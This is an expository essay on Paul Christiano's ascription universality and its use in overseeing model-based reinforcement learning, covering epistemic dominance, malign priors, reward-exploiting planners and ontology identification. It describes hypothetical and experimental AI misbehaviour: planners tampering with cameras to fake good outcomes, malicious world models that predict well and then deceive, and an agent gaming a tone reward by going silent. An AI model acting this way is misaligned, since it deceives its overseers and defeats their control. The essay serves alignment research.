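# Christiano's Application of Ascription Universality to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

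## The planning agent, the overseer, and what it means to know as much as the agent

"Universality and model-based RL" is a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI agent through rewards for what it does. In model-based RL, the agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan what to do. The overseer is the system that supplies or checks the agent's goals, models or rewards. Christiano asks whether an overseer that knows everything the agent knows could keep the agent working toward what people want. He calls this level of knowledge "universality", and in companion essays he applies the idea to other ways of training AI.

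In most supervision, a grader who knows less than the agent may reward work that the grader would reject if they knew all the relevant facts. Planning makes this worse, because a planner searches through many possible actions, including ones that score well for bad reasons, and picks the one with the highest score.

### The agent and its bad objective

Christiano described this kind of agent in "An unaligned benchmark" (2018). The benchmark is a plausible design for a powerful AI with no particular safety measures. A safe design has to perform about as well as the benchmark, or developers will feel pressure to use the unsafe one.

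The agent has three parts, which train in parallel. A generative model takes a sequence of actions and samples the observations, such as camera images, that would follow. It learns by predicting the agent's recorded experience. A reward function scores a sequence of actions and predicted observations. It learns by predicting the scores people give to such sequences. The third part pairs a policy, which proposes the next action, with a value function, which estimates future reward.

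Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning procedure, connects these parts. It builds a tree of possible futures by sampling, with more samples on the branches that have scored well. The policy suggests actions to try, the generative model samples what would happen, the reward function scores the result, and the value function estimates the reward beyond the end of the tree. The search usually finds a better action than the policy would alone, so training moves the policy toward that action and the value function toward the search's estimate. The improved policy then makes the next search better. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go with roughly this loop, but it had the exact rules of the game and a clear win or loss at the end. Christiano's agent has to rely on a learned model and a prediction of human scores instead.

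That substitution creates what Christiano called the problem of a bad objective. The agent optimizes for sequences of actions and observations that look good to people. While its plans are simple, people can judge whether each step makes sense. Once it plans much better than they do, they can no longer follow the reasons for individual actions and have to judge a plan by the observations they expect it to produce. Those observations show only part of the world, so a plan that feeds false images to the cameras can score as well as one that improves what they film, and it may be much easier to carry out. Extra cameras show more of the world, but a planner that can fake the feed from one camera may be able to fake several.

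Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, later restated the problem using the example of a planner that tampers with its cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is happening. They observed that the prediction model in some sense "knows" about the tampering, because it had to predict the tampering to predict the images. So the agent already has information that would change the human score, but the graders do not.

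### A stronger overseer, and the 2019 design

No unaided person could know everything that a very capable planner knows. Christiano proposes building a better overseer through iterated amplification, which starts with a person and a weak question-answering model. The person splits a hard question into smaller ones, sends those to many copies of the model and combines the answers. This team is slower than a single copy of the model but more capable. Developers then train a new model to imitate the team's answers, give the person copies of the new model, and repeat.

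Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe. In the first round, each copy can perhaps look up the strength of one grade of steel, and the person has to put together everything else. Some rounds later, a single copy can answer whether the deck will withstand the wind at a particular site, a question that used to take a whole team. The person can then work on larger questions.

If every imitation step worked perfectly, the process would approach an ideal called HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is a tree of humans in which the human at the top answers a question with the help of other humans, who answer subquestions with the help of more humans, and so on. Nobody could run such a tree at the size the theory needs, but it is useful for separating what an ideal team of this kind could work out from how close a trained model comes to that ideal.

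In the 2019 design, amplification takes over the two places where the benchmark agent got its picture of the world and its goals. It supplies a probability distribution over world models, which predict what will follow from the agent's actions, and a separate distribution over utility functions, which assign a number to how good an outcome is. An ordinary planner such as Monte Carlo tree search then looks for actions with high expected utility. If p(M) is the probability of world model M and q(U) the probability of utility function U, the planner looks for the plan a that maximizes

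Σ p(M) · q(U) · 𝔼[U | M, a],

where the sum runs over all the pairs of models and utility functions.

A small change in these weights can reverse the planner's decision. Suppose there are one utility function and two world models, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A plan is worth 10 if the likelier model is correct and −50 if the other one is. Its expected utility is 8 − 10 = −2, so the planner chooses to do nothing, which is worth 0. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same plan is worth 9 − 5 = 4, and the planner goes ahead. Developers can use an off-the-shelf planner and benefit from any progress in planning, but the distributions it receives limit how good its choices can be.

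### Epistemic dominance

The phrase "knows everything the agent knows" is too vague to support an argument, so Christiano proposed a definition in a 2019 companion essay, *Towards formalizing universality*. He represents a set of beliefs as a table that lists an expected value for each quantity anyone might ask about. For a yes-or-no question, coded as 1 or 0, the expected value is the probability of yes.

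Christiano rejects accuracy about every quantity as the test of whether one table is better informed than another, because nothing could pass it. A doctor who learns that a patient has a cough is better informed than before, but if the cough raises the doctor's estimate of flu and the patient has no flu, that estimate has become less accurate. A program that prints "yes" in reply to everything will, by luck, be right about many theorems, including some that a careful reasoner is less sure of.

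He therefore compares the two tables from the standpoint of an observer who has beliefs of their own. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, and 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for the two sets of beliefs under comparison. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼², with respect to 𝔼, if the following equation holds for all bounded quantities X and all properties Φ of a suitably "nice" kind:

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Here Φ stands for a piece of information about the two tables, and the vertical bar means "after learning". The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is the observer's estimate, after learning Φ, of the entry for X in 𝔼¹'s table. The equation requires the two estimates to agree for every Φ.

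Let X be 1 if a certain network is secure and 0 if it is not. Let 𝔼¹ be the beliefs of an overseer A, and 𝔼² those of a computation C. The observer learns that A's probability for X is about 0.9 and C's is about 0.2. The right side of the equation is then about 0.9, so dominance requires the observer to expect 0.9 as well. If the observer instead settles on 0.55, they think C has noticed something A missed, and A does not dominate C for that observer. C's low probability may well be informative, but dominance requires that A has already taken account of whatever makes it informative.

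By "nice", Christiano means roughly that Φ is simple to define and open in the product topology. In practice, this limits the observer to approximate information about finitely many entries in the tables, so it can learn that an entry is about 0.9 but not that it is exactly 0.9. The condition is meant to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. For example, suppose X is 1 if A's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Then no estimate of X can be correct. Christiano thinks some form of continuity is the minimum needed to rule out such paradoxes, but he does not claim that his version of the condition is final.

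Dominance is a strong requirement. Under the equation, an observer who learns only what A believes, and nothing about C, must still replace their own estimate with A's. But Φ covers only the beliefs of A and C, so information from a third party could still give the observer good reason to overrule A.

### Ascription universality

Applying this definition requires filling in both tables. Christiano fills in the overseer's table by asking it questions in some fixed language and taking the answers as its beliefs. This method would work poorly for a computation whose answers don't reveal what it has worked out, or one that never produces answers in words, so for C he allows any "reasonable" way of ascribing beliefs to it.

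*Towards formalizing universality* gives several examples of ascribing beliefs to programs. Someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can infer from its moves what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 for 113327, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, then in a sense it knows that 113327 is prime. An ascription counts as reasonable when the person making it doesn't have to do the hard reasoning. It would be unreasonable to say that a program that always prints "yes" knows Fermat's Last Theorem, because whoever made the ascription would have to supply the proof. Christiano gives no formal test for reasonableness and calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

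Christiano's scheme does not need to find a computation's true beliefs, because the overseer has to dominate every reasonable ascription of beliefs to it. The scheme therefore avoids an objection that would be serious for one that did need to find them. One commenter on the essay argued that beliefs cannot, in general, be deduced from behavior, since an imperfect agent's outputs fit many combinations of beliefs and errors. Having to dominate strange ascriptions as well adds little difficulty. For example, someone could decide that an addition program has opinions about what pleases God, but nothing the program computes would make those opinions accurate, so they are easy to dominate.

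No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, because there is always a computation more sophisticated than the overseer. Christiano therefore considers a family of question-answering systems, A[C], in which the overseer grows with the computation it has to match. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every computation C. He hopes A[C] needs to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown. Whether HCH is universal in this sense is a separate and harder question.

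To satisfy the definition, an overseer may have to account for methods that the observer does not understand. Christiano gives the example of a computation that searches over simple programs for one that labels a set of training images well, then runs that program on a new image. The observer may not know how the program works but still expect it to be right, because it was right before. If the program's label depends on a certain curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs, it is reasonable to say that the computation believes the curve is there. The overseer then has to know about the curve, along with anything else that the program's success gives the observer reason to believe. Much of the difficulty of universality comes from methods like this one, which have worked well before but which the observer cannot explain.

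### The dispute over the observer

Dominance is relative to a particular observer, and this is the most contested feature of the definition. The observer could be wrong to trust the overseer, so it is fair to ask how much reassurance that trust provides.

Christiano's defense starts from the reason people worry about advanced AI, which is that they have an argument that something bad will happen. If C devises a plan to trick A[C], but A[C] is universal from our standpoint, then we do not expect the trick to work, and the argument no longer gives us reason to worry about it. In the comments, he gives the example of a computation that proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor would work, A[C] knows about it. He concedes that bad things might happen anyway and that people should keep looking for further reasons to expect them. He also accepts that C may succeed by luck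 if it relies on an assumption that A regards as silly but that turns out to be true. Anyone who searches through enough computations will also find one that fools A, in which case Christiano would apply universality to the whole process, including the search.

The observer's trust has to survive learning any finite set of facts about what A and C believe, so it cannot depend on the observer not knowing those facts. But the guarantee is still relative to the observer's beliefs. In Christiano's example of a product built at Google, universality could at most establish that Google's engineers believe their AI serves the user reasonably well. A user with different beliefs might disagree, but Christiano points out that this is true of anything engineers build.

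A more technical complaint is that the overseer has to know every fact that the observer knows. If the observer has just thought of a random number, an overseer that cannot name it fails the test, however much else it knows. A commenter suggested a weaker condition, under which an observer who has learned A's estimate of X should gain nothing from further information about A and C. A reply in the thread gave a counterexample. Suppose A knows two values, Z₀ = 0 and Z₁ = 1, and the observer knows only which of them X refers to. If X is Z₁, A estimates X at 0.5 because it cannot tell which value X refers to. An observer who then learns A's estimate of Z₁ revises their own estimate of X to 1. The further information helped, so the weaker condition fails too, again because the observer knows something that A does not.

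The dependence on an observer causes the most trouble when the humans inside the overseer work under restrictions. Christiano expects that people in HCH would have to see only a limited range of inputs, because arbitrary inputs could lead them to behave badly. These people would lack some of an ordinary observer's knowledge, so the overseer would not be universal from that observer's standpoint. Christiano's remedy is to judge universality from a similarly impoverished standpoint, and a commenter asked why anyone should trust that. He replied with the example of an AI that you would expect to do good if you did not know much chemistry. It might cause a disaster that any chemist could foresee, but he thinks that overall you should not expect a safety problem. This is more an intuition than an argument, and he seems to agree. In *Towards formalizing universality* he calls the dependence on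 an observer an artifact of his approach and hopes for a definition based on justified belief, a concept that philosophers have long tried to define without giving him what he needs.

### What universality gives an overseer that hands out rewards

The definition applies most clearly to model-free reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from rewards without planning over an explicit model of the world. The problem there is known as informed oversight. For example, an overseer might reward an agent for writing original stories, and the agent might copy one from an obscure book. Even an overseer cleverer than the agent may give the story full marks, because it has not searched every book and the agent needed to find only one. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a wiki that hosted early writing about alignment, gives a precise condition for avoiding this. The reward must be an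 efficient estimate of true utility relative to the agent, which means that the agent cannot foresee where the reward will err. An overseer more intelligent than the agent may still fail to meet this condition.

Dominance does. Let U(a) be the true utility of action a, and let the overseer pay a reward equal to its own expectation, r(a) = 𝔼¹[U(a)]. Assume that the agent always takes the action with the higher reward. It chooses a₁ over a₂, so r(a₁) > r(a₂). Let Φ contain that fact, plus anything else we have learned about what the overseer and the agent believe. Because the overseer dominates the agent from our standpoint,

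𝔼[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = 𝔼[r(a₁) − r(a₂) | Φ] > 0.

We must therefore expect a₁ to be the better action. In the copied story example, the equality in the calculation would fail if the overseer did not dominate the agent. If we learned that the agent believed "this text comes from that book", we would rate the story lower, but the overseer's reward would stay high. An overseer that dominates the agent would already have lowered the reward to account for that belief.

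The same equation implies that an observer who trusts the overseer's estimates, even after seeing the whole list of them, doesn't expect the chosen action to turn out worse than its estimate. This resolves the familiar statistical worry that an agent picking the best-scoring action from a long list should expect some disappointment, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

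A simpler policy would be for the overseer to give low marks to anything it does not understand. This would reduce the agent's performance, because it could never take actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. A less careful competitor could take them. Letting the agent explain each action does not clearly help, since a capable agent could look for harmful plans that come with convincing explanations.

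The argument relies heavily on assuming that the agent always takes the better-rewarded action. An agent can earn perfect rewards throughout training and then behave differently in a situation that training didn't include. Universality gives the overseer access to what the agent knows now, but the agent may not yet "know" what it will do later. The result concerns only whether the rewards favor the right actions, and it is convincing on that point if the overseer dominates the agent.

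When the agent plans over a learned model, the overseer supplies world models and utility functions instead of scoring each action. The planner uses them to compare many futures that the overseer never examines, so the overseer's judgment no longer directly determines the agent's choice. This raises two further problems. The distribution over world models may give weight to a malicious model that predicts well in order to gain influence and misuse it later. The utility function may also be unable to extract the facts it needs from the world model. If that model is a detailed simulation of physics, for example, something has to locate the people among the particles before anyone can judge how they are doing.

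## How the overseer could keep malicious hypotheses out of the world model

A Bayesian learner gives every model it considers a starting weight, and these weights form its prior. After each observation, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The learner's own prediction, called the mixture, is the weighted average of the models' predictions. A model that predicts well therefore gains influence, regardless of why it predicts well.

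This becomes a problem when the learner considers a very wide range of models, because some may contain agents with aims of their own. If an agent inside a model works out that people are basing decisions on the model's predictions, it has a reason to predict accurately so that the learner gives the model more weight, and to make a false prediction later, when one would serve its aims. Benign induction means learning from data without giving influence to these malicious models.

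### Why a broad prior might favor malicious models

Christiano first made the argument about the Solomonoff prior, an idealized method of learning that prefers simple explanations. It covers every program that could output the data, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program counts as simple even if it simulates a universe for billions of years.

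Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) argues that some very short programs simulate universes that could produce intelligent life. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under fixed rules, takes as few as 6 bytes to write in some languages. Xu guesses that a suitable starting pattern would take another 8 bytes, and that a rule for reading the program's output from one of the cells would take about 2 more. By comparison, he thinks it would take at least a million bytes to describe the situation of someone using the Solomonoff prior for an important decision.

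Intelligent beings in such a universe could discover its physics and realize that their universe is one of the programs in the prior. They could work out which cells the simplest output rules would read, and take control of those cells. They could then look for other universes where someone relies on the prior, simulate that person's observations and output them accurately. Once their program had gained enough weight, they could output whatever would influence an important decision in their favor.

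A direct model of our own universe could be longer than this detour, because it must specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the data comes from, such as one camera on one planet. The simulated beings don't need to be given all of this information about location, since they care only about places where predictions affect important decisions. Xu guesses that they could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand decisions. Concentrating on the rest multiplies the weight they give it by between 10⁹ and 10¹², the same advantage as a program 30 to 40 bits shorter. This is often called the anthropic update.

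Xu compares the detour to programming in an awkward language where you have to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. If the language has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, the shortest way to write almost any program is to use that command. The program then bypasses any security features that the awkward language has and Python lacks.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then turn malicious because it contains a universe whose beings choose that strategy themselves, so it needs no instruction to turn malicious. Xu is answering the objection that such a program must be longer than one that just predicts correctly.

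The argument may extend beyond the Solomonoff prior, which no computer could calculate. Christiano has applied similar reasoning to neural networks, whose training also favors some explanations over others. A reviewer of Xu's essay thought the danger requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations, and enough intelligence to reason about which universes are likely to contain simulators.

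### Rejecting malicious models

In Christiano's first remedy, the overseer examines each world model before the planner uses it. To carry out its strategy, a malicious model has to work out its aims and when a false prediction would serve them. Because the model does this reasoning, it is reasonable to ascribe to it beliefs about its own aims. A universal HCH would dominate those beliefs, so it would know the aims too. If the overseer asks HCH whether the model is trying to mislead anyone, HCH can answer yes, and the overseer can remove the model.

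This filter can reject a malicious model before it has made a false prediction. HCH has to determine whether an agent inside the model is choosing the model's predictions for their effect on whoever uses them. Merely containing people who lie and scheme can't be grounds for rejection, because any good model of the world will predict how such people behave.

*Nuances with ascription universality* raises a harder problem. Suppose a system searches for ways to betray its users and then trains a second system that only stores the results, like a table of situations and responses. The second system is just as dangerous, but it does no reasoning that would justify ascribing an aim to it. The essay suggests also counting the beliefs of any system that helped create the one being examined. The filter would then need access to the whole process that produced a world model, which tools for making a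 finished model transparent might not provide.

### Giving the learner a better prior

Christiano's other remedy is to use HCH as the prior, which removes the advantage that lets malicious models gain weight. The beings in Xu's argument do well because they reason better than the prior that contains them. They notice that important decisions are rare and concentrate on those, which the Solomonoff prior cannot do. If HCH is universal, it already accounts for any good reason the beings have to expect one observation over another. We should then expect a malicious model to predict no better than the mixture as a whole, and to do worse whenever the beings distort a prediction for their own ends.

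In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 essay, Christiano described this goal as "epistemically competitive" with an attacker. He preferred it to writing down the right prior by hand, because an attacker could exploit any flaw the designers missed.

To illustrate the remedy with made-up numbers, suppose that the mixture gives a probability of 50% to each outcome that actually occurs, while a malicious model gives it 46.7%. The model loses about 0.1 bit per prediction relative to the mixture, so its weight falls by a factor of about 2^0.1 each time. After 200 predictions, its weight has fallen by a factor of about 2²⁰, or roughly a million. If it started at 1%, it is now about one in a hundred million.

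Now suppose that the malicious model matches the mixture exactly until one decisive prediction. After the first 200 predictions, it still has its original weight of 1%. It then predicts that a certain plan would be worth 1,000, while all the other models predict a loss of 1. The plan's expected utility is 10 − 0.99 = 9.01, so the planner carries it out. If the malicious model had started with a weight of one in a million, the expected utility would have been about −1, and the planner would have done nothing.

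A better prior stops a malicious model from gaining weight by outpredicting the mixture, but it does not take weight away from a patient model. Safety against a patient model depends on HCH giving it a low enough initial weight, and that weight must be lower the more extreme the utility the model can predict. Universality helps here only if HCH has good reason to think such models are rare. The filter does not have this weakness, but it also relies on universality, so an overseer that is not universal could lose both protections at once.

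Better reasoning could also lead HCH to trust the attackers. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a learner that makes the anthropic update for itself. Aliens could respond by building many copies of the learner and feeding them the same data as the original, perhaps on real planets that they run as zoos. The aliens would then control most learners with that data, and a learner that reasons correctly about its location might expect to be one of theirs. Giving more weight to copies whose decisions affect more of the universe might help, but the learner would need to know which parts of the universe matter before it had learned much about the universe. The essay is pessimistic about this and reports that Christiano was too.

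### How strong is the case for malicious models?

Some critics doubt that malicious models would ever gain much weight. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) objects that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computer program could not use it or simulate anyone else using it. This counts against the literal version of the argument, but such beings could still try to predict someone who uses a computable approximation of the prior.

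Another objection is that a large enough data set would rule out malicious models. It rests on a theorem that if a program of length K predicts the data correctly, the Solomonoff mixture's total loss over all time exceeds that program's by at most about K bits. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) pointed out that a similar bound holds for a computable version that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. Someone replied that the bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. A malicious model can predict correctly for any length of time first, and a single false prediction at the right moment may add only a few bits of loss. Another commenter, on the essay about benign induction, also expected attackers to diverge from the truth only late, which would make a long period of passive observation a poor defense.

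*Changing my mind* is by a former skeptic, who had assumed that reasoning with the Solomonoff prior is correct, so that if the prior gave weight to being in a simulation, we should too. The author changed their mind because the prior does not include the assumption that it is running on a computer. Under the prior, its data could as easily come from the inside of a star as from a robot's camera. People know that anything making predictions about our universe must be somewhere that can support a mind or a machine. A direct model needs extra program length to encode this fact, while simulators who target decision-makers account for most of it without that extra length.

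The author still sees many obstacles to such an attack. The attackers' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early, and contain enough computing power for a huge number of simulations. Its inhabitants also have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. The author argues that simple-to-describe moments for an attack eventually become rare, so as time passes without any intervention, the learner should gradually conclude that nobody is going to intervene. But this could take many years. In a reply quoted in the essay, Wei Dai suggested that simulators could prevent the learner from reaching that conclusion by stopping each simulation after they intervene and starting a new one from a point where nothing unusual has happened. Overall, the author guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and leaves open whether the question matters for alignment at all.

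### A planner can exploit small weights by itself

The story about simulated universes is speculative, but the difficulty with patient models does not depend on it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about a common safety technique. Developers let an agent pursue reward but keep it close to a "base policy", a model that imitates people they trust. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly how much evidence the agent's actions would give an onlooker that the agent, and not the base policy, chose them. In the theorem, the base policy is a Bayesian mixture over programs with a Solomonoff prior.

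Let ν be any program in the mixture, and let E be an event that has never happened. Now write a second program, ν′, that copies ν until E occurs and then pursues near-maximal utility. Cohen and colleagues show that ν′ is longer than ν by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the utility function, v is the level of utility to exceed, ξ is the probability that the mixture gives to the history so far, and d is a small constant. Before E, the two programs make identical predictions, so data cannot separate them. The weight of ν′ is therefore always at least 2^−Δ times the weight of ν. When E occurs, the agent can adopt the near-optimal policy, and the KL divergence stays below a limit proportional to Δ.

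The limit does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. A near-optimal policy for a flawed utility function may be disastrous, even if the people in the training data would never behave that way.

ν′ is in effect a patient model, but it need not contain anything that plots against anyone. The planner searched for high utility and found a possibility that the mixture had not ruled out. The theorem does not apply directly to Christiano's agent, which uses its mixture to predict the consequences of plans and has no KL limit. The theorem also assumes a prior based on program length. A prior from HCH could give ν′ far less weight if HCH had good reason to think that the trusted people would not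 suddenly change their behavior. The result is still good evidence that more data cannot make up for a bad prior.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, in which an agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, which the scoring model rated as neutral, or 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its KL allowance to switch to silence and needed little more to stay silent. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above that of the agent with the larger allowance in about 89% of cases. The failure was mild and the system weak, but the agent exploited a simple behavior that the imitated people would rarely show.

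One way to handle a patient model is to ask for help when it finally disagrees with the others. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that considers only the models with the most weight and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person it is imitating for help. Suppose one leading model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help the other 70% of the time. If the true model of the person is among those it considers, the requests become rare over time. Cohen and colleagues show that this imitator would also make a safe base policy, though they leave open how to approximate it efficiently.

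The prior still determines how many requests the imitator needs. Christiano pointed out that the number could grow with the ratio of the malicious models' weight to the correct model's weight. If the correct model takes 100 more bits to specify than the malicious ones, the ratio is about 2¹⁰⁰, which would make the method useless. One of the designers replied that a malicious model has to compute the truth before deciding when to lie, so the honest part should be shorter than the whole model. Christiano answered that part of a program can be longer than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

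### "Learning the prior"

Christiano developed the idea of a better prior in a 2020 proposal called "Learning the prior". Suppose that a data set D contains questions x with known answers y, and that developers want answers to a different set of questions, D*. Normally they would train a neural network on D and hope that it generalizes well. Christiano instead proposed searching for a body of background knowledge, Z, that maximizes

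log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over D. People judge how plausible Z is, and how likely each answer would be if Z were true. Neural networks learn to imitate these judgments, so the step from D to D* relies on human views about what is plausible.

Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, illustrated this with photographs of dogs. If every husky in D is standing on snow, a network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on huskies standing on grass. A person would find "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" more plausible, even though both rules fit D equally well. Barnes called the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A major difficulty is that people may not be able to put into words everything a network can learn.

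Amplification was meant to let Z grow into something like a library, with each person reading only the parts relevant to one question. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a 2022 review of the idea, Christiano moved away from this picture about a year after proposing it. He had come to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network itself. The researcher Geoffrey Irving reached a similar view and also questioned whether anyone could estimate Prior(Z) for a very large Z. If Z consists of 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 0.004%. But real statements depend on one another, and people can consider only a few at a time.

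Checking the statements in small groups doesn't solve this, as the review shows with a four-sided die. Suppose the three events are "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Any two of them occur together with probability 1/4, and so do all three. If the last event is "2 or 3" instead, every pair still has probability 1/4, but all three can't occur together. Someone who checked only pairs couldn't tell the two cases apart.

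The review also gives a reason to doubt that the scheme would deal with malicious models even if these problems were solved. The final network learns to imitate human judgments, but it could do so for its own reasons and stop when it no longer expects anyone to correct it.

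## How the utility function could use everything the world model knows

Even a perfectly accurate world model may describe the world in terms that a utility function cannot use. Suppose the model simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. For each plan, it predicts where more than 10²⁸ atoms will end up. The utility function has to depend on whether Alice and Bob are well, but the prediction doesn't identify which atoms make up Alice or indicate whether she is well. Alignment researchers call the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones ontology identification.

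The 2018 agent avoided this task by scoring predicted camera images, so it rewarded plans that fool the camera. A utility function that uses the model's internal state could do better, because a tampered camera differs physically from a working one. But it has to pick out which of the countless physical differences matter.

Universality is necessary for the utility function to use everything the world model knows. Suppose a plan would fill the room with carbon monoxide, which has no color or smell. The world model simulates the gas entering Alice's blood. If the overseer that supplies the utility function misses this, the planner will score the plan as though Alice were healthy.

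Whether universality is also sufficient depends on what counts as knowing. If the simulation knows that Alice is ill, a universal overseer knows it too. But one could also say that the simulation knows only about atoms, and that someone else has to infer that Alice is ill. An overseer could then know everything the simulation knows without knowing that Alice is ill.

Christiano's test is whether the person ascribing the belief has to do the hard work. The answer is unclear here because finding an illness among 10²⁸ atoms takes work, but the simulation has already computed everything the illness consists of. *Towards formalizing universality* acknowledges the fuzziness and assumes, for now, that some reasonable ascription includes beliefs about Alice and Bob. Some useful computations have no hidden knowledge of this kind. Christiano thinks linear regression, which fits a simple formula to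 data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't.

Because the overseer has to dominate every reasonable ascription of beliefs to the simulation, nobody has to decide which one is correct. If one ascription implies that Alice is ill and another that she is pretending, the overseer must be better informed than both. This answers the objection that the same behavior fits many sets of beliefs, but it does not settle which ascriptions are reasonable. If ascriptions of beliefs about people don't qualify, the definition guarantees nothing about people.

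### Bridging hypotheses

Assuming they do qualify, HCH has to translate facts about atoms into facts about people. Christiano suggests that it start by checking the physics. HCH can work out what the simulation's laws imply and see that they predict past observations well, which is evidence that the laws are accurate. It can then search for a bridging hypothesis, a proposed translation from the model's internal quantities to facts stated in human terms. For example, it might propose that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice and that certain vibrations in the air near it are her words.

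A bridge gains support if it explains facts that HCH already has, for example if the vibrations match a recording of what Alice said. It also gains support if the translated simulation obeys rules that people already accept, such as the rule that Alice is never in two places at once. A wrong translation would probably break such rules constantly.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a bridge takes 200 bits to write down, so HCH gives it a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. Suppose also that HCH correctly predicts every yes-or-no fact about the room with the bridge but can only guess without it. Each independent fact then doubles the odds in favor of the bridge, so 200 facts bring the odds to about even, and another 20 raise them to about a million to one.

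HCH still has to find the bridge among an enormous number of candidates. Christiano hopes this search isn't much harder than the search that found the physics. The physics was selected because it helped to explain high-level facts, so the program that uses it must already contain part of the bridge. This argument is more persuasive for a program that answers questions about people than for one that predicts camera images. An image predictor needs a rule for turning atoms into pixels, which may not help much in judging whether a person is well.

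### Reasoning that people would not recognize

To explore ways of making predictions that are less familiar than physics, Christiano imagines a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a square table of numbers, A. Row i stands for a property of the world, X(i), which is 1 if the property holds and 0 if it does not. X(0) is the property that the market rises. The entry A(i, j) plays the role of 𝔼[X(i)X(j)], the probability that X(i) and X(j) both hold. The program contains no description of the other properties.

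The program makes the table obey rules that real probabilities obey:

- If X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), then A(i, j) ≤ A(i, k).
- If the context shows that X(i) is true, then A(i, j) = A(j, j).
- The table is positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the properties has a negative expected square.

The program picks the table with the largest log determinant among those that satisfy these rules and outputs A(0, 0) as the probability of a rise.

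A small example shows that this strange procedure can give sensible answers. Let X(1) be certainly true, and let p be the probability of a rise. With only these two properties, the determinant is p − p², which is largest at p = 0.5, a reasonable forecast for someone who knows nothing. Now add a property X(2) that has probability 0.8 and guarantees a rise. The determinant becomes 0.8(1 − p)(p − 0.8), which is largest at p = 0.9, the sum of 0.8 and half of the remaining 0.2.

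If the table has thousands of unlabeled rows, an overseer could confirm that the forecasts are good without knowing what the rest of the table means. One row might represent fraud at a major bank. HCH therefore needs a way to translate rows into properties and a reason to trust the translated table. Christiano doesn't want HCH to depend on an argument that the method works, because such an argument could be harder to find than the program itself, and some good methods may have none.

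HCH would instead have to infer that the table is trustworthy from how well it predicts. It could suppose that, under a certain bridge, the table obeys the rules and also happens to predict well. Or it could suppose that the real world tends to match tables with a large determinant, which would explain both facts. Christiano hopes that this second explanation is simpler exactly when people would, on reflection, trust the table. He calls this discussion "pretty speculative", and he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would let him check it.

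### True, or true only where people can check

A bridge can fit all the evidence and still be wrong about things nobody can check. Christiano discussed a similar case in an exchange about informed oversight. Suppose you trust the mathematician Ramanujan's intuitions because you have checked many of them against proofs, and his intuitions also suggest facts you can't check. Your evidence fits the hypothesis that his intuitions are true, but it also fits the hypothesis that they are true only in the cases you can check. Christiano answered that a Bayesian can trust the unchecked intuitions as long as the first hypothesis has the higher prior.

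A commenter objected that the second hypothesis could still get a probability of almost 50%, which would be unsafe in a scheme that relies on many such judgments. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and added that an error of this kind is probably not catastrophic unless the process is optimizing to make the system fail.

Both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, so their relative odds depend only on the prior. If the extra condition takes 10 bits to state, the second hypothesis has a probability of about one in a thousand, far below 50%. But over a thousand such independent judgments, the chance of at least one error is about 62%, so the commenter's worry about repetition still applies. Christiano's point about optimization is also less reassuring when a planner is involved. If the utility function's bridge captures "Alice would look well to anyone who checked" instead of "Alice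 is well", the planner will search for plans that exploit the difference, even if no part of the world model is malicious.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

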